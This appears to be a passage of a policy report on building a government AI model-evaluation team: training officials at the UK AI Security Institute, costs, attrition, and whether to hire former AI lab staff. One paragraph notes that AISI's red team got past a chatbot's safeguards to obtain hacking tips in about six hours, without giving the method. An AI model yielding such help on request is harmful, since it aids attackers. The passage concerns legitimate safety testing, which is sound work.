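If Britain agrees, the next 12 officials would spend a year at AISI, where they would take up the time of about three senior evaluators. AISI has helped other governments before. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, met Australian government leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. Hosting a dozen trainees would take much more staff time, so the plan includes £500,000 to pay for the mentors.

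Security rules could limit what the trainees see. AISI advertised a job on its cyber team that required a security clearance, for which applicants normally need five years' residence in Britain. Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser, told GovInsider that such rules can stop experts from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. The two governments would have to recognise each other's clearances, or the trainees would have to work on less sensitive tests.

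The arrangement also relies indirectly on the former AI lab staff at the AI Security Institute. A government that refused even this help would have to learn from academics and contractors, and would probably take longer.

Meanwhile, the first eight officials and six fellows would learn at home beside the contractors. By month 12, about 22 of the 40 staff should be able to do their part of the work unaided. That is enough to run routine cyber tests on public models, while laboratory scientists check answers about pathogens or chemicals.

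### From month 12 to month 36

Another 16 officials and six fellows should start by month 24, so that they finish their training before the deadline. Teaching them would take the equivalent of five and a half evaluators for a year. The officials returning from AISI would have to do much of the teaching, although they would have only just qualified. This is the weakest point of the plan, and a delay here would push back everything after it.

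A year's training is a fairly optimistic assumption, since resident inspectors at the NRC spend several months on a basic level before they begin the apprentice level. Some trainees will also leave. If one in eight officials and fellows leaves each year, close to the NRC's rate in 2025, the government would have to train six replacements a year. At month 36, about 54 of the 60 staff would be able to work unaided. About 20 of the 26 officials and fellows who had joined by month 12 would still be there, with the two years' experience that elicitation requires.

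The £7.5 million a year covers only the people in the table. At AISI's ratio of funding to technical staff, a team of 60 would need nearly £40 million a year. A new body could need less, because AISI's budget also pays for policy staff and research grants. But computing and support could easily cost more than the evaluators.

Free computing from AI companies would reduce the team's costs but weaken its independence. HM Treasury has announced that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. A body that tests those companies' models should pay for its own computing.

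### What the team still could not do

A team without frontier training experience may be good at getting past safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. The New York Times reported that the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Davies works with lab alumni, so the team's success doesn't prove that a team can do without them.

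Explaining a failure is harder. Suppose a new model scores 20 per cent on questions about laboratory work, down from its predecessor's 35 per cent. The team can change the prompts, repair the tools and, if it has the weights, train the model further. If the score stays at 20 per cent, the team may not know why, but someone who had seen similar drops during model training might know what to check next.

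Until it has that experience, the team should report how hard it tried to get a model to do something and avoid claiming that the model cannot do it. It could ask AISI or a second contractor to repeat the most important tests. But under a strict exclusion, the contractor would also have to supply people who had never worked for an AI company, and Christoph already describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin. The team's lack of experience would also make it harder to question a developer about its training methods or to advise ministers on rules for training.

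### Adding five lab alumni

Suppose the government allows five of the 60 staff to be lab alumni. They must sell their shares in every AI company, as Ian Hogarth sold a stake in Anthropic after joining AISI. They may not test a former employer's models or set general danger thresholds. No more than two may come from the same company, so at least three could work on any given model.

| Version | Annual staff cost | First in-house staff who can do elicitation alone |
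|---|---|---|
| No lab alumni | £7.5 million | About month 27 |
| Five alumni replace five contractors | £7.1 million | About month 12* |
| Five alumni replace five trained officials | £8.0 million | About month 12* |
| Five alumni at double pay replace five contractors | £8.0 million | About month 12* |

Strict exclusion therefore saves or costs about £400,000 a year, depending on whom the alumni would replace. Recusal could make alumni more expensive. If each had to stay out of a fifth of the work and had nothing else useful to do, the cost per productive year over five years would rise from £179,000 to £224,000, which is still less than a contractor would cost.

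The larger drawback of excluding people from AI companies is a delay of about 15 months before the team can do its own elicitation. Even then, the team would lack experience of frontier training. In return, the government avoids recusals and the risk of losing a key person over a quarrel with a former employer, as happened with Collin Burns. It also avoids building its timetable around five people who may never accept the job.

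If the five do come, they should spend about half their time teaching. If each trainee needs a quarter of a mentor's time, the five could supervise ten people a year, and some of their knowledge would stay with the team when they leave.
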